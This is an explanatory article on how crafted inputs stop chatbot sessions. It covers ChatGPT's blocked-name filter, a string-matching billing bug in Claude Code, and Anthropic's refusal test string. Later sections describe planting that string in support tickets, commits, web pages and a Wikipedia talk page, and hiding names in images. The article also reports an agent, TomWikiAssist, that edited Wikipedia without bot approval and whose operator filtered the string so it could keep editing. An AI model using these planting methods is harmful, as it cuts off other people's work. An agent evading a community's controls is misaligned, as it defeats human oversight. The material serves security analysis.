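# How crafted inputs stop or disrupt chatbot products

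## What happens between a message and its answer, and where can it stop?

A chatbot product such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a large language model, which is a program that continues text, and the ordinary software around it. The software adds other material to the user's message, sends it all to the model, and displays the result, usually with checks along the way. Some inputs disrupt this process, causing the assistant to break off mid-sentence, return an error, repeat itself endlessly, or refuse every message that follows. The user may type such an input, or someone else may plant it in a web page or file that the assistant later reads.

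In security engineering, denial of service means making a service unavailable or unusable for someone entitled to use it. Session disruption is the narrower case that affects only one conversation or one user's account, while the service runs normally for everyone else.

### From the keyboard to the model

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page. The app, on a phone or in a browser, sends the message in a request to the provider's API (application programming interface), which programs use to reach the model. Companies that build chatbots on another company's model use the same kind of API. Anthropic, which makes Claude, documents its API in particular detail. Other providers arrange the stages somewhat differently, and all of them change them often, so the details below are as of autumn 2026 unless otherwise dated.

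Early in the process, validation software checks the form of the request and returns a numbered error if something is wrong. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists 400 for a fault in the format or content, 413 for a request that is too large (the limit is 128 MB for an ordinary message), 429 when the customer has reached a rate or spending limit, and 529 when the API is overloaded. Requests pass through the network company Cloudflare before they reach Anthropic's servers, and Cloudflare sends the 413 itself, so the model never receives the oversized request.

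Next, the software assembles the context, which is everything the model will read before it answers. It includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the earlier turns of the conversation, any notes a memory feature has kept from previous chats, and the web page the user asked about. The model retains nothing between turns, so the software resends the stored conversation with each new message. This process, called context replay, is one reason a single bad input can keep causing failures.

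Assembly sends instructions and data to the model through the same channel. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces many security problems to this shared channel. It compares them to SQL injection, in which a database runs a stranger's text as a command. A sentence in the web page can therefore affect the model as if the user had typed it. In indirect injection, someone other than the user places text in such material to influence the assistant's behaviour.

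The software then splits the context into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. A few entries in the vocabulary are control tokens, which mark structure, such as the end of a text, rather than content. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once. Long chats reach this limit, though less often than they used to. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshoot Claude error messages*, the Claude app summarises earlier messages as a chat nears the limit if the user has a paid plan and has code execution switched on.

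Many products also run a safety classifier, a separate model that scores the input and can stop the response. A string filter is simpler: it acts when an exact word, name or phrase appears. In late 2024, ChatGPT couldn't print certain people's names, apparently because of such a filter.

### How generation runs, and how it ends

A chatbot generates its answer in a loop, one token at a time. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) describes the loop in its simplest form. Given the tokens x₁ to xₙ, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, appends it as xₙ₊₁, and runs the model again on the longer sequence, so a 500-token answer takes 500 rounds. In the survey's description, the software picks the most probable token, but real products usually allow some randomness.

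The loop has no fixed length. Normally it ends when the model produces a control token that marks the end of the answer. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the number of rounds, and so the amount of computation, therefore depends on the model's output, which an attacker can steer.

The API reports why each answer ended in a field called the stop reason. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven values. The usual one is `end_turn`, which means the model finished its answer. Four others record that the text reached the developer's length limit, filled the context window, or hit a stopping phrase the developer had chosen, or that the request was refused. The last two concern tools. One means the model has written a structured request for a tool, such as a web search or a calculation, and generation has stopped. Software then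 runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and generation starts again. The other is used when Anthropic's own servers run the tools. By default, they pause after ten rounds and wait for the developer's program to send the unfinished answer back. If the program has no code to do this, the user gets an incomplete answer and no error message.

A response can have a normal stop reason and still be empty. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes returns two or three tokens with no content and reports `end_turn`. This usually happens when a developer's program has added a line of text after each tool result. The model continues the pattern by ending its turn so that the next line can be added. The user then sees a blank response, although the API has recorded a success.

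Most chat apps stream the answer, showing the text while the model is still producing it. The server sends a series of small events, and the stop reason, which indicates how the answer ended, arrives in one of the last. By then, the app has usually displayed most of the answer. Errors can also arrive late. The API sends the success code, 200, when the stream opens, but Anthropic notes that an overload error can still occur during the stream.

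Streaming also limits output filters, which are classifiers or rules that check the model's text on its way to the user. Unless a filter holds the text back, it can only cut off an answer that the user has already begun to read. Anthropic therefore has separate billing rules for classifier refusals that arrive before any output, with empty content, and those that arrive mid-stream, after part of the answer.

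The table gives one possible stop at each stage. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting ChatGPT Error Messages* supplies the ChatGPT wordings.

| Stage | One thing that can stop the answer | What the user then sees |
|---|---|---|
| App | A browser extension interferes with the page | In ChatGPT, "There was a problem preparing your chat" |
| Request validation | The request breaks a format rule and the API returns a 400 | An error notice, worded by the app's developer |
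| Context assembly | A retrieved page contains a planted instruction to write an end token first, a proof of concept that Vassilev and colleagues describe | An empty reply |
| Tokenisation | The text comes to more tokens than the chat has room for | In Claude, a notice about "the length limit for this chat" |
| Input classifier | The classifier objects before the model has written anything | No answer, with a notice if the app supplies one |
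| Generation | The text reaches the length limit | An answer that breaks off, often in mid-sentence |
| Output filter | The classifier objects to text already under way | Part of an answer, then nothing more or a notice |
| Streaming | The connection drops | Part of an answer, or "A network error occurred" in ChatGPT |
| Display | The page freezes | A blank screen or endless loading, even if the server finished the answer |

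### Model-level and system-level failures

A model-level failure occurs in the text the model generates, which loops, stops early, or never reaches an answer. A system-level failure comes from the software around the model, such as a filter, a classifier, request validation, the serving engine (the program that runs the model on the provider's machines), or the app. Users can easily confuse the two because both leave them without an answer.

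A mistaken refusal can be a model-level failure or a system-level one. Suppose a student asks a harmless question about computer viruses. If the model writes that it can't help, it produces that sentence token by token like any other text and finishes with an end token, so the stop reason is `end_turn`. This is a model-level failure. If a classifier halts the response instead, the stop reason is `refusal` and the failure is system-level, since the model may have been halfway through a good answer. A student who explains the homework may persuade the model, because the explanation becomes part of what it reads. For classifier refusals, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* instructs developers to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the refusal, or clear the history, because otherwise the refusals will continue.

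The same page sorts refusals into three types by the form in which they reach the developer's program:

- a classifier stop, which arrives as a response with the stop reason `refusal`;
- a 400 error, when the input fails validation checks, among them checks for copyright;
- ordinary text, when the model itself refuses.

Only the last of these is model-level. A program that looks for errors will detect only the 400 code, and even that is ambiguous, since Anthropic also uses it for badly formed requests and some spending limits. The classifier stop returns the success code. In a batch job (many requests submitted together), Anthropic counts refused requests as successful, so an operator who watches error rates might not notice that the product is turning away a large share of its users.

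What the user learns depends on the app. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* stated that a classifier stop came with no message, so developers had to write their own. By autumn 2026, the response also included a policy category and a short explanation, which an app may show or leave out. Some apps tell users whether a content filter or a lost connection stopped the answer. The chatbot product meinGPT, which offers models from several providers, has separate entries for the two on its help page, *Chat error messages*. The page suggests trying another model after a block because filters differ between providers. Developers can automate this switch with a fallback, which sends the refused request to another model. That model answers instead, and the user may never find out that anything stopped.

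Anthropic's own wording doesn't always distinguish the two levels. In its guide to stop reasons, Anthropic explains `refusal` as Claude declining to respond, then attributes the stop to safety classifiers. A reader could reasonably conclude that the model made the decision.

Stops at the length limit are harder to classify, because the fault can be in the model or in the settings. If a model repeats one paragraph until it hits the limit, the fault is in the model, even though software ended the answer. But a developer who sets the limit at ten tokens and asks for an explanation of quantum physics (an example Anthropic uses) will cut off an answer that was going well, and that fault is in the settings. The stop reason is the same in both cases because it records only what ended the text, so it is useful evidence of the cause but not proof.

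### Who loses the service, and who caused it

Failures differ in scale as well as location. For the Claude app, Anthropic uses the word "incident" only for disruptions that affect all or most users, and posts these on a public status page. It treats capacity shortages as normal operation and doesn't post them. A message too long for one chat affects only that chat. The same error message can appear for failures of very different scale. In April 2024, ChatGPT customers saw "Something went wrong" during a fault that lasted about ten hours, according to OpenAI's *Elevated errors on ChatGPT* (2024). OpenAI also lists that message as a possible sign of trouble in a single user's browser.

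Disrupting a service for all its users has traditionally taken enough requests to exhaust a network or a server. Gu and colleagues contrast this with attacks in which one ordinary-looking request causes a disproportionate amount of computation. Whether such a request affects other users depends on the system's spare capacity, its caps and timeouts, and whether their requests run on the same hardware.

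Intent also separates an accident from an attack, even when the software behaves identically. If a user pastes in a document that happens to trigger a filter, that is an accident. It is an attack if someone else puts the same passage in a shared file, knowing what it will do to the next assistant that opens it. Neither of the two best-known classifications of AI security risks handles all of this well.

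NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's purpose. Vassilev and colleagues define an availability breakdown in generative AI as an attack that disrupts the ability of "other users or processes" to get timely and consistent access to a system's outputs or functions. They exclude design flaws that cause failures without an adversary. The definition therefore covers a person who plants a passage to disrupt a chatbot, but not a user who ends their own chat by accident. The taxonomy discusses availability attacks on chatbots under indirect injection, where a third party mounts the attack and often harms the primary user. It describes planted instructions that give the model a time-consuming task before it answers, forbid it to use a tool such as search, or corrupt the format of its output.

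The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues treats direct attacks less consistently. Its index lists ordinary prompt injection under availability as well, but the chapter on direct prompting gives misuse, privacy and integrity as example goals and omits availability. NIST has acknowledged an error on the index page since June 2025, so the chapters are the safer guide. The report covers attacks that increase energy use and delay only under predictive AI, the older systems that classify or forecast. That looks dated, since Gu and colleagues devote much of their survey to such attacks on language models.

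OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a community of security practitioners that publishes ranked lists of risks. Its 2025 list for language-model applications groups these attacks by the resource at stake. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers applications that let users run "excessive and uncontrolled inferences" (an inference is one run of the model on an input). The entry replaced an earlier one on denial of service and includes floods of requests, inputs larger than the context window and unusually demanding queries. It also includes "denial of wallet", where the attacker runs up the victim's bill, and theft of a model by copying its answers, because all of these exploit the same lack of limits. Most of the recommended defences are limits on input size, request rate and processing time.

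This fits overload well but session disruption poorly, because a phrase that triggers a classifier uses almost no resources, and a usage cap wouldn't prevent the disruption. NIST's availability category covers cases where a third party planted the phrase, but neither scheme covers a user who typed it innocently.

OWASP (2026) replaced the 2025 list with a new edition, dated August 2026, after checking its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* shows unbounded consumption moving from tenth place to sixth in the new edition. The rise is weak evidence that chats are breaking off more often, because the 2025 category combines outages with large bills and stolen models.

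## How can a single name or word end a chat?

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that it couldn't write the name David Mayer. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) dates the first public question about it to a Reddit post on 26 November. Within about a week, users and reporters had found five more names that failed the same way: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. *Incident 855* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, covers all six names and gives the date as 30 November.

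ChatGPT showed two messages in these cases, "I'm unable to produce a response" and "There was an error generating a response", and then ended the chat. When the business magazine Entrepreneur tried some of the names, the user couldn't type another message and could only regenerate the answer, which brought the error back. The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) reports that when users asked "Who is David Mayer?", ChatGPT began to answer, then stopped, erased what it had written and showed the error message instead.

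### Why the evidence points to a filter on the output

Ars Technica attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter that checks the model's output before it reaches the user. OpenAI didn't answer the site's questions about the names, so the evidence for this filter comes mostly from outside tests.

A string filter that worked this way would be simple. As the answer streamed, software would add each new piece of text to what had already arrived and compare the result with a list of forbidden strings. Nothing would happen at "David", but once "David Mayer" was complete, the app would receive an error instead of the rest of the answer. Because ChatGPT streams its answers, the opening could appear and then vanish.

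In Ars Technica's tests, the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API or in the Playground, a site where developers try out models. The models there could write "Jonathan Turley", so the fault lay in software specific to the ChatGPT product.

A user on OpenAI's community forum reached the same conclusion with a different test. The post, *David Mayer bug! Triggers error sending his name*, reports that ChatGPT understood the name in base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a different string of letters and digits. If the model had been trained to avoid this person, encoding the name shouldn't have helped much once the model decoded it. But a rule that compares characters would find no match in the encoded name. This is one person's test and weaker evidence than the API comparison, but the two are consistent.

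404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports, however, that ChatGPT still failed when the user spelled the name backwards and asked for it to be read from right to left. This is consistent with the base64 result if the filter checks ChatGPT's output. A filter on the user's message would have let the request through, because the reversed name doesn't match the forbidden string. An output filter would stop the correct reply, which has to contain the name written the right way round. The base64 user apparently got a reply that showed understanding without spelling the name out.

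404 Media also claimed that typing one of the names anywhere in a prompt was enough to end the chat, even mid-conversation. *Incident 855* likewise describes filters that block prompts. If that were right, the rule would have applied to the user's text, and the output-filter account would be wrong or at least incomplete.

The erased answer is strong evidence against a check that screens the prompt before generation. "Who is David Mayer?" contains the full name, yet ChatGPT began to reply, and such a check would have left nothing to erase. A slow check on the prompt that ran alongside generation could produce the same effect, so the evidence isn't conclusive. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center quotes its director, the law professor Zittrain, as saying that the failure happened when someone asked ChatGPT "a question for which my name is the answer". Such a question need not contain his name.

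An output filter alone can easily explain 404 Media's observation, because a chatbot that gets a question about a person nearly always repeats the person's name in its reply. To check for a second filter on the input, a tester could include the name in a prompt and ask for a one-word answer that leaves it out, but 404 Media doesn't describe such a test. The output filter explains everything in these reports, though they don't rule out an additional check on the input.

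The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024) reports that when someone asked ChatGPT why it had been unable to say "David Mayer", it replied that it wasn't sure and could normally mention any name. If the filter ran on text after the model had produced it, the model had no information about the filter, and its reply was a guess.

### Where the list came from

The oldest known entry on the list of blocked names is Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he went to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower who exposed the misconduct. In 2023 he threatened to sue for defamation and gave OpenAI 28 days to act. According to Ars Technica, OpenAI settled the matter that April by agreeing to filter out the false statements. The site's reporters ran into the error in mid-2023 while writing about Hood. Techdirt's *The Curious Case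 Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* separately reports that, about a month after Hood's threat, one of the blog's readers had posted comments saying that ChatGPT broke on his name. The filter had therefore existed for at least a year when the name "David Mayer" made it famous.

OpenAI gave two explanations for the Mayer case. A spokesman, Metin Parlak, first said that the company didn't comment on individual cases, and that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people "to protect their privacy". On 3 December, OpenAI told the Guardian that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name" and kept it out of responses. The two statements are compatible. OpenAI could well have had a tool that blocked names for privacy reasons, with one name on its list by mistake, and that is roughly how The New York Times reports the company's position. The second statement also comes closest to officially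 confirming the output filter, since it refers to a name "appearing in responses".

OpenAI had lifted the block on Mayer by then. The New York Times found that the names Turley, Faber, Zittrain and Hood still triggered errors in December 2024, and Scorza was on the list that Ars Technica published the same week. Those tests are almost two years old and don't show whether ChatGPT still fails on the five names in autumn 2026.

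Why each person was on the list is much less clear. The table gives what reporters found.

| Name | Who | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | Threatened a defamation suit in 2023 |
| Jonathan Turley | Law professor at George Washington University | Wrote in April 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a harassment claim against him, citing a newspaper article that didn't exist; he told 404 Media that he hadn't sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him |
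| Guido Scorza | Italian lawyer and data protection expert | Posted in 2023 about using European privacy law to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted |
| Jonathan Zittrain | Law professor at Harvard | Has lectured on the right to be forgotten, but says he never asked for a block |
| David Faber | News anchor at CNBC | None; Techdirt guesses at a privacy request |
| David Mayer | No identified person | A mistake, according to OpenAI |

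Ars Technica claimed in a headline to know why the names stop ChatGPT. Techdirt called this false because the article offered much the same speculation as everyone else's. Benj Edwards, who wrote the article, argued in the comments that the filter dated from the Hood settlement, that its purpose was to stop ChatGPT from inventing things about people, and that OpenAI read his articles and hadn't disputed any of this.

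Edwards's account of the mechanism is well supported, and so, to a slightly lesser degree, is his account of Hood, where Techdirt reached the same conclusion. His other claims have weaker support. His article says only that the other names were "likely" filtered because of complaints and that the first filter "possibly" appeared in April 2023. A company's silence about an article doesn't confirm it either.

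The complaint theory also has exceptions. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, but his name worked normally when Ars Technica tried it. Zittrain hadn't complained, yet his name triggered the error. Another theory linked the list to The New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI, which cites work by both Turley and Zittrain, but 404 Media and Ars Technica tried other authors cited in the suit and got no errors. The title of *Incident 855*, "Names Linked to Defamation Lawsuits", therefore overstates the evidence, since Hood threatened a suit, Turley said he had filed none, and Walters, who did sue, isn't on the list.

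The database's entry also includes a machine-made classification that gives the cause as "AI" and files the incident under lack of capability or robustness. If the outside tests are right, the model could write the names, and ordinary software stopped it. A researcher using the database to count model failures would wrongly include this incident.

### How an outsider could use the filter

Someone else can also end a user's chat by putting a name in an image the user uploads. According to Ars Technica, Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at the data company Scale AI, made an image of a mathematical equation and added "David Mayer" in a light font that a person could barely read. When a user gave ChatGPT the image, the session stopped, and the user had no obvious way of knowing why.

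The image stores its writing as pixels, not text, so a string filter had nothing to match when the user uploaded it. The model most likely read the faint writing along with the equation and repeated the name in its answer, which the filter then stopped. This method works better on models that are better at reading small or pale print.

Ars Technica raised a second possibility, that a site owner could add one of the names to a page to keep ChatGPT from processing it. Its own article contained the blocked names, so it would probably have had this effect by accident. Ars Technica predicted this but doesn't report a test. If the filter covered only the output, the method would have been less reliable, because ChatGPT could read a page with "Brian Hood" in the footer and summarise the rest without writing the name. An attacker would have had to put the name where a summary couldn't avoid it, or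 add an instruction to repeat it.

An attacker could have planted the name with almost no skill and no access to the victim's account. The damage was limited to a lost conversation, which is a nuisance for someone who wants help with homework but more serious for someone who loses an afternoon's work.

### People who share a name

A string filter cannot tell one David Mayer from another. Ars Technica guesses that hundreds or thousands of people have the name, and gives the example of a teacher who has a pupil called David Mayer and wants help sorting a class list. ChatGPT would have failed at the task, although it had nothing to do with the person the block might have protected.

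One popular theory linked the block on "David Mayer" to a theatre professor of that name in Manchester. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used the same name as an alias, and The New York Times reports that the match disrupted the professor's travel, froze his payments and blocked his academic correspondence until he died in 2023, aged 94. OpenAI wouldn't say whether his case had anything to do with the block. The other popular theory involved David Mayer de Rothschild, but he told the Guardian that he hadn't asked for a block, and ChatGPT answered questions about "David de Rothschild" without difficulty. Reuben Binns, who researches computing and AI at Oxford, told The Wall Street Journal that data protection needs some way to make shared names unique.

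The block did respond to a real legal problem. ChatGPT is widely used, and its answers gave Hood a false criminal record. European law gives people a "right to be forgotten", which lets them have certain information about themselves removed, and The Wall Street Journal notes that someone could in theory invoke it against a chatbot as well as a search engine. But as Techdirt points out, a language model isn't a database with an entry for each person. OpenAI couldn't look up the false claim about Hood and delete it. Blocking his name was quick, and it worked in the narrow sense that ChatGPT stopped repeating the claim.

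The filter also stopped ChatGPT from saying anything true about Hood, including that he had been the whistleblower. Turley complained to The New York Times that the program first falsely named academics and then, after someone raised the error, effectively erased them. The filter covered only ChatGPT, so it didn't affect what the same models might write about Hood in products that other companies had built on the API.

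Techdirt argues that liability should fall on people who publish a chatbot's output without checking it, in which case OpenAI would need no blocklist. That would cover newspapers and bloggers, but it would do less for someone whose prospective employer asks ChatGPT about them and believes the answer without publishing it.

Ending the conversation was a separate decision from blocking names, and it is harder to defend. ChatGPT could have said that it couldn't discuss the person and let the user carry on. That would have met the legal demand equally well, and Goodside's image would have caused little disruption.

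### OpenClaw and Claude Code in 2026

Reports from spring 2026 suggest that Anthropic had a string rule for a different purpose, deciding how to bill a request, in its programming assistant Claude Code. Claude Code works inside a developer's project and reads its files and recent history.

OpenClaw is an open-source program for running AI agents, and many people ran it on Claude through a flat-rate subscription. Agents that work around the clock use far more computing power than a person typing. On 3 April 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced that subscriptions would no longer cover OpenClaw and similar tools, and that their users would have to pay separately. The Indian Express' *‘First they copy…’ OpenClaw creator hits back at Anthropic policy charging extra* (2026) quotes his reason, that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools".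 Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) also reported the policy. To enforce it, Anthropic needed a way to recognise which program had sent a request.

Later that month, a bug report showed that the method could go wrong. Arthur, in *When Your Coding Agent's String-Matcher Becomes a Billing Decision*, recounts the report, which a developer filed on 25 April. Claude Code had charged the developer $200.98 for "extra usage", although 86% of the plan's weekly allowance remained. The developer looked for the cause by testing commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to each saved change, one after another. The trigger was the file name HERMES.md in a recent message. Hermes is another agent program of the same type as OpenClaw. The lower-case name, HERMES.txt, and a real file called HERMES.md that the message didn't mention all had no effect. This looks like a simple string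 filter, because a safety classifier that judged meaning would be unlikely to depend on capital letters.

Anthropic acknowledged this bug on the forum Hacker News, where Thariq of the Claude Code team, who posts as trq_, promised everyone affected a full refund plus credits worth a month's subscription. He said the company's support process hadn't been able to pass such a complicated bug to its engineers. A commenter in the same discussion quotes Anthropic's explanation that the bug came from a fault in the detection of outside tools, combined with the way Claude Code copies a project's recent history into the system prompt. The detector had treated the user's commit messages in that history as signs of an outside tool.

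The OpenClaw reports followed on 30 April, after the developer Theo Browne posted about them on X, and were less consistent. In a Hacker News thread, a user called abdullin described making an empty project with one commit, whose message contained a scrap of data naming OpenClaw, and then sending Claude Code the single word "hi". The connection dropped at once, and the account's session usage went to 100%. A second user repeated the test and got a 400 error saying that the account was out of extra usage, but the session usage didn't jump. A third found that the prompt went through but cost $0.20 in extra usage. At least two others couldn't reproduce any of these effects, and one person had been using Claude Code to manage an OpenClaw installation for weeks without trouble.

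A billing rule would explain both the second and third results. If the rule moves a request from the subscription to extra usage, an account with credit pays and gets an answer, while an account without credit gets an error. The rule wouldn't explain the jump to 100%. Some attempts to reproduce the results may have failed because Anthropic had already changed the rule or because it applied only to some accounts, as commenters suggested. Thariq's statement was about HERMES.md and didn't mention OpenClaw, so the evidence about OpenClaw is a handful of first-hand tests that partly agree.

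Some of the behavior that users blamed on a ban was probably unrelated to one. Several users complained that Claude denied knowing what OpenClaw was, and took this for censorship. Others in the thread pointed out that the program only took that name in late January 2026, too late to be in the training data of the Claude models then available. Another user's chat ended with the usage limit reached right after the user gave Claude a link to OpenClaw's website, though the user acknowledged that this could have been a coincidence.

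The ChatGPT filter apparently acted on what the model wrote, so an attacker had to get the model to repeat the name. In Claude Code, the rule applied to text the model was about to read. The prompt in abdullin's test was just "hi", and the text that triggered the rule was in the project's history, where a stranger could have put it. Commenters quickly noticed that maintainers who disliked AI tools could add such a string to a commit, and anyone who downloaded the project and opened it in Claude Code might lose their allowance or pay extra. One suggested hiding the text on web pages in white lettering. No one in the thread reported trying either method on a victim, and the tests covered only commit messages that users had written themselves.

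Arthur accepts that Anthropic may need a way to detect outside tools, but objects to where it put the check. A string match can't distinguish a file name that a colleague typed two years ago from the same name sent by an agent program today, and the customer pays for the mistake. He prefers a proposal from the Hacker News thread to run a separate check on the whole request afterward, adjust the bill only when the pattern is clear, and keep a log that the customer can inspect. This would use more of Anthropic's computing power, but a stray word in a commit message would no longer stop anyone's work.

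In May 2026 Anthropic lifted its ban on using outside tools with its paid plans and gave them a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Because the credit is separate, Anthropic still has to detect which program sent each request.

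## How did a documented test string become a way to stop Claude?

Users found the names that stopped ChatGPT by accident. Anthropic, by contrast, published a string that stopped Claude in its own instructions for developers.

From the Claude 4 models on, a safety classifier could end a streamed answer partway through, at first without any message. Anthropic's sample response from September 2025 consists of the word "Hello" and two dots. A program that didn't check the stop reason would have shown the user this fragment as if it were the whole answer.

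Developers had to write code for this case and then check that it worked. A prompt that broke Anthropic's policies was an unreliable test, because they couldn't be sure that the classifier would react, or at which point in the answer. Anthropic told developers to send a refusal test string as their prompt instead. It was a label in capital letters followed by 64 random-looking letters and digits, too long for anyone to type by chance. Nick Frichette explains in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that the string produced a refusal every time, so developers could test how their apps handled partial text and the missing message.

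### The antivirus precedent

Makers of antivirus software had solved a similar problem decades earlier. People wanted to check their scanner or rehearse their response to an infection, but the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research (EICAR) warns that using a real virus for this is like setting fire to the office dustbin to test the smoke detector. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* instead offers a harmless 68-character file, developed with another group of researchers, that scanners treat as a virus.

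*Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti Malware Testing* (2018), from the anti-malware testing standards body AMTSO, lists two purposes for the test file: checking whether a scanner is installed correctly and seeing what happens when it finds a virus. Claude's refusal string served the second purpose by letting developers see what an app did after a refusal, but it couldn't show how well the classifier recognised dangerous requests.

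Under EICAR's definition, a test file must begin with the 68-character test string, have only blank space after it, and be no longer than 128 characters in total. An article that quotes the string halfway down doesn't qualify, so a scanner that follows the definition should ignore the article. Anthropic's string had no such protection. The documentation told developers to use it as a prompt, but it also worked inside longer text that Claude read from a file or web page.

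People misused the EICAR string too. In *A few things about EICAR that you may be not aware of…*, the security blog Hexacorn mentions attackers who entered the string as a user name or password, causing antivirus software to delete the log in which it appeared. Hexacorn already called this old news in 2017. A log full of other text doesn't meet EICAR's definition, so the scanners presumably applied a looser rule.

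### How other people's text reached the classifier

In a test, the developer writes the whole prompt. In a working product, the context also includes text from other people, and the string had the same effect there. Frichette lists four routes:

- a form field whose contents the product copies into its prompt;
- a collection of documents, support tickets or wiki pages that the product searches for relevant passages;
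- the output of a tool, such as an error log, which the product adds word for word;
- a chat with several participants, where one person's message enters the history that everyone shares.

Suppose a company uses Claude to help with customer complaints, and a stranger submits a ticket containing the string. The company's software stores the ticket. When an employee later asks for a summary of the week's complaints, the software includes the ticket in the context it sends to Claude. The classifier stops the response, and the employee gets a blank or incomplete answer. The stranger needed no access to the employee's account. If the app keeps the ticket in the conversation, it will send the string again with the next question, and that response will fail too.

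Frichette warns that an attacker could use the string to halt any process that depends on Claude's answer, such as code review. A customer on a shared platform could put the string in their own sessions to keep an automated compliance check from examining them. The refusal would also reveal that a product runs on Claude, which could help someone plan a more specific attack. Frichette's page links to a report of malware that uses the technique.

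Frichette credits Austin Parker with the original post about the problem. In January 2026 Lizzie Moratti, who posts as morattisec, wrote that the page documenting the string could apparently stop Claude. A user only had to give Claude a link to the page and ask what it was. A developer who wanted Claude's help with refusal handling could therefore have lost the chat by sharing the official instructions.

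Moratti also pointed out a second string with a similar format. Anthropic had documented it for testing how programs handle redacted reasoning, but when Frichette tried it on several models, it didn't reliably work as documented.

### Website owners who wanted to keep Claude out

In early 2026 the programmer who blogs as Aphyr put the refusal string on every page of his site to try to reduce the large amount of spam he was getting from language models. When he asked Claude about a page containing the string, the app displayed a notice that began "Chat paused" and stated that Claude Sonnet 4.5's safety filters had flagged the chat.

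Aphyr found that a new copy of the string didn't always take effect at once. Claude would report that it was downloading a page when it was often reading from a cache shared between users. He expected the change to take a few days to reach the cache. For his tests, he avoided the delay by asking Claude to open addresses it had never seen.

He also found that the string worked only inside the HTML tag that marks computer code, not in a page's header or an ordinary paragraph. A reader commented that the string had failed on his own sites, where he hadn't tried that tag. Aphyr doesn't say why the tag mattered. Claude's software may have converted each page to Markdown, a simple text format, before the model read it. Such converters often insert a backslash before each underscore in ordinary text but leave code unchanged. The string contained underscores, so the added backslashes would have prevented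 an exact match.

Long before this, site owners had complained about AI companies' crawlers, which collect web pages automatically. 404 Media's *Websites are Blocking the Wrong AI Scrapers* (2024) reports that Anthropic's crawlers visited the repair site iFixit nearly a million times in one day. Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, blamed an unnamed crawler for 73 terabytes of downloads in a month and more than $5,000 in bandwidth charges.

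The usual defence is robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a site crawlers may visit. Crawlers can ignore it, and site owners have to keep it up to date. In July 2024, hundreds of sites were blocking two retired Anthropic crawlers but not the company's current one, ClaudeBot. Anthropic then told 404 Media that ClaudeBot would also obey entries naming the retired crawlers.

The refusal string didn't depend on a crawler's cooperation, and site owners didn't have to know any crawler's name. But it didn't save bandwidth, because Claude's software had to fetch the page before the classifier could react. It also didn't stop crawlers from collecting the page for later training. It was a weak defence against spam, because a spammer could use a different model, or use Claude without opening Aphyr's blog.

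Readers bore much of the inconvenience. When someone asked Claude to translate one of Aphyr's posts, or to compare it with several other articles, the whole chat paused. The notice mentioned safety filters, so the reader could easily have thought their question had broken a rule.

Site owners could also block Claude without stopping anyone's chat. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reported in September 2025 that the Claude app identified itself as "Claude-User" when it fetched a page. A site owner could set the server to reject requests under that name. Claude would then fail to open the page and could tell the user so, although an older cached copy might remain available for a while.

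One of Aphyr's readers asked whether scattering the string through his own code projects would make Claude refuse to work on them, and Aphyr thought it would. Another complained that publicity would ruin the trick, because someone would now write software to remove the string. Aphyr replied that anyone who wanted to keep the string secret should ask Anthropic to take it out of the documentation.

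### The string on a Wikipedia talk page

In March 2026 Wikipedia editors used the string against an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on its own. The agent ran on Claude and edited under the name TomWikiAssist. On 6 March volunteers flagged its work as machine-written. By then it had written several new articles, including one on the Long Bets project. Wikipedia already prohibited using AI to write articles from scratch, and the agent had no approval to run as a bot.

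The most detailed account of what the string did is *The Refusal String Attack*, a 9 March post by the agent TomWikiAssist on its own blog. An editor had put the string on the agent's talk page, where Wikipedia users leave each other messages, with a comment about testing "the claude killswitch". The agent ran on a schedule, and according to the post, every session that fetched the page ended.

According to the post, finding the cause took twelve hours. The sessions produced no error message, so the failure looked like a timeout or a bug. The logs recorded violations of Anthropic's usage policy, which suggested that the agent was doing something forbidden. Its operator removed the Wikipedia task, but this didn't help because the string was already in the stored context. He finally changed the code to replace the string before the model read it, and cleared the old context.

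A language model wrote this account, and other sources support only parts of it. *TomWikiAssist*, an article on The Wikipedian, a blog about Wikipedia, also reports that the agent fell silent after an editor first posted the string. When an editor tried again several days later, the agent kept writing and accused the editor of harassment. That editor then looked through the project's public code and found that the operator had changed it between the two attempts to filter the string. This is the best outside evidence that the first attempt worked, since the operator would have had little reason to filter a string that did nothing. The article includes a disclosure that Claude helped analyse the talk pages.

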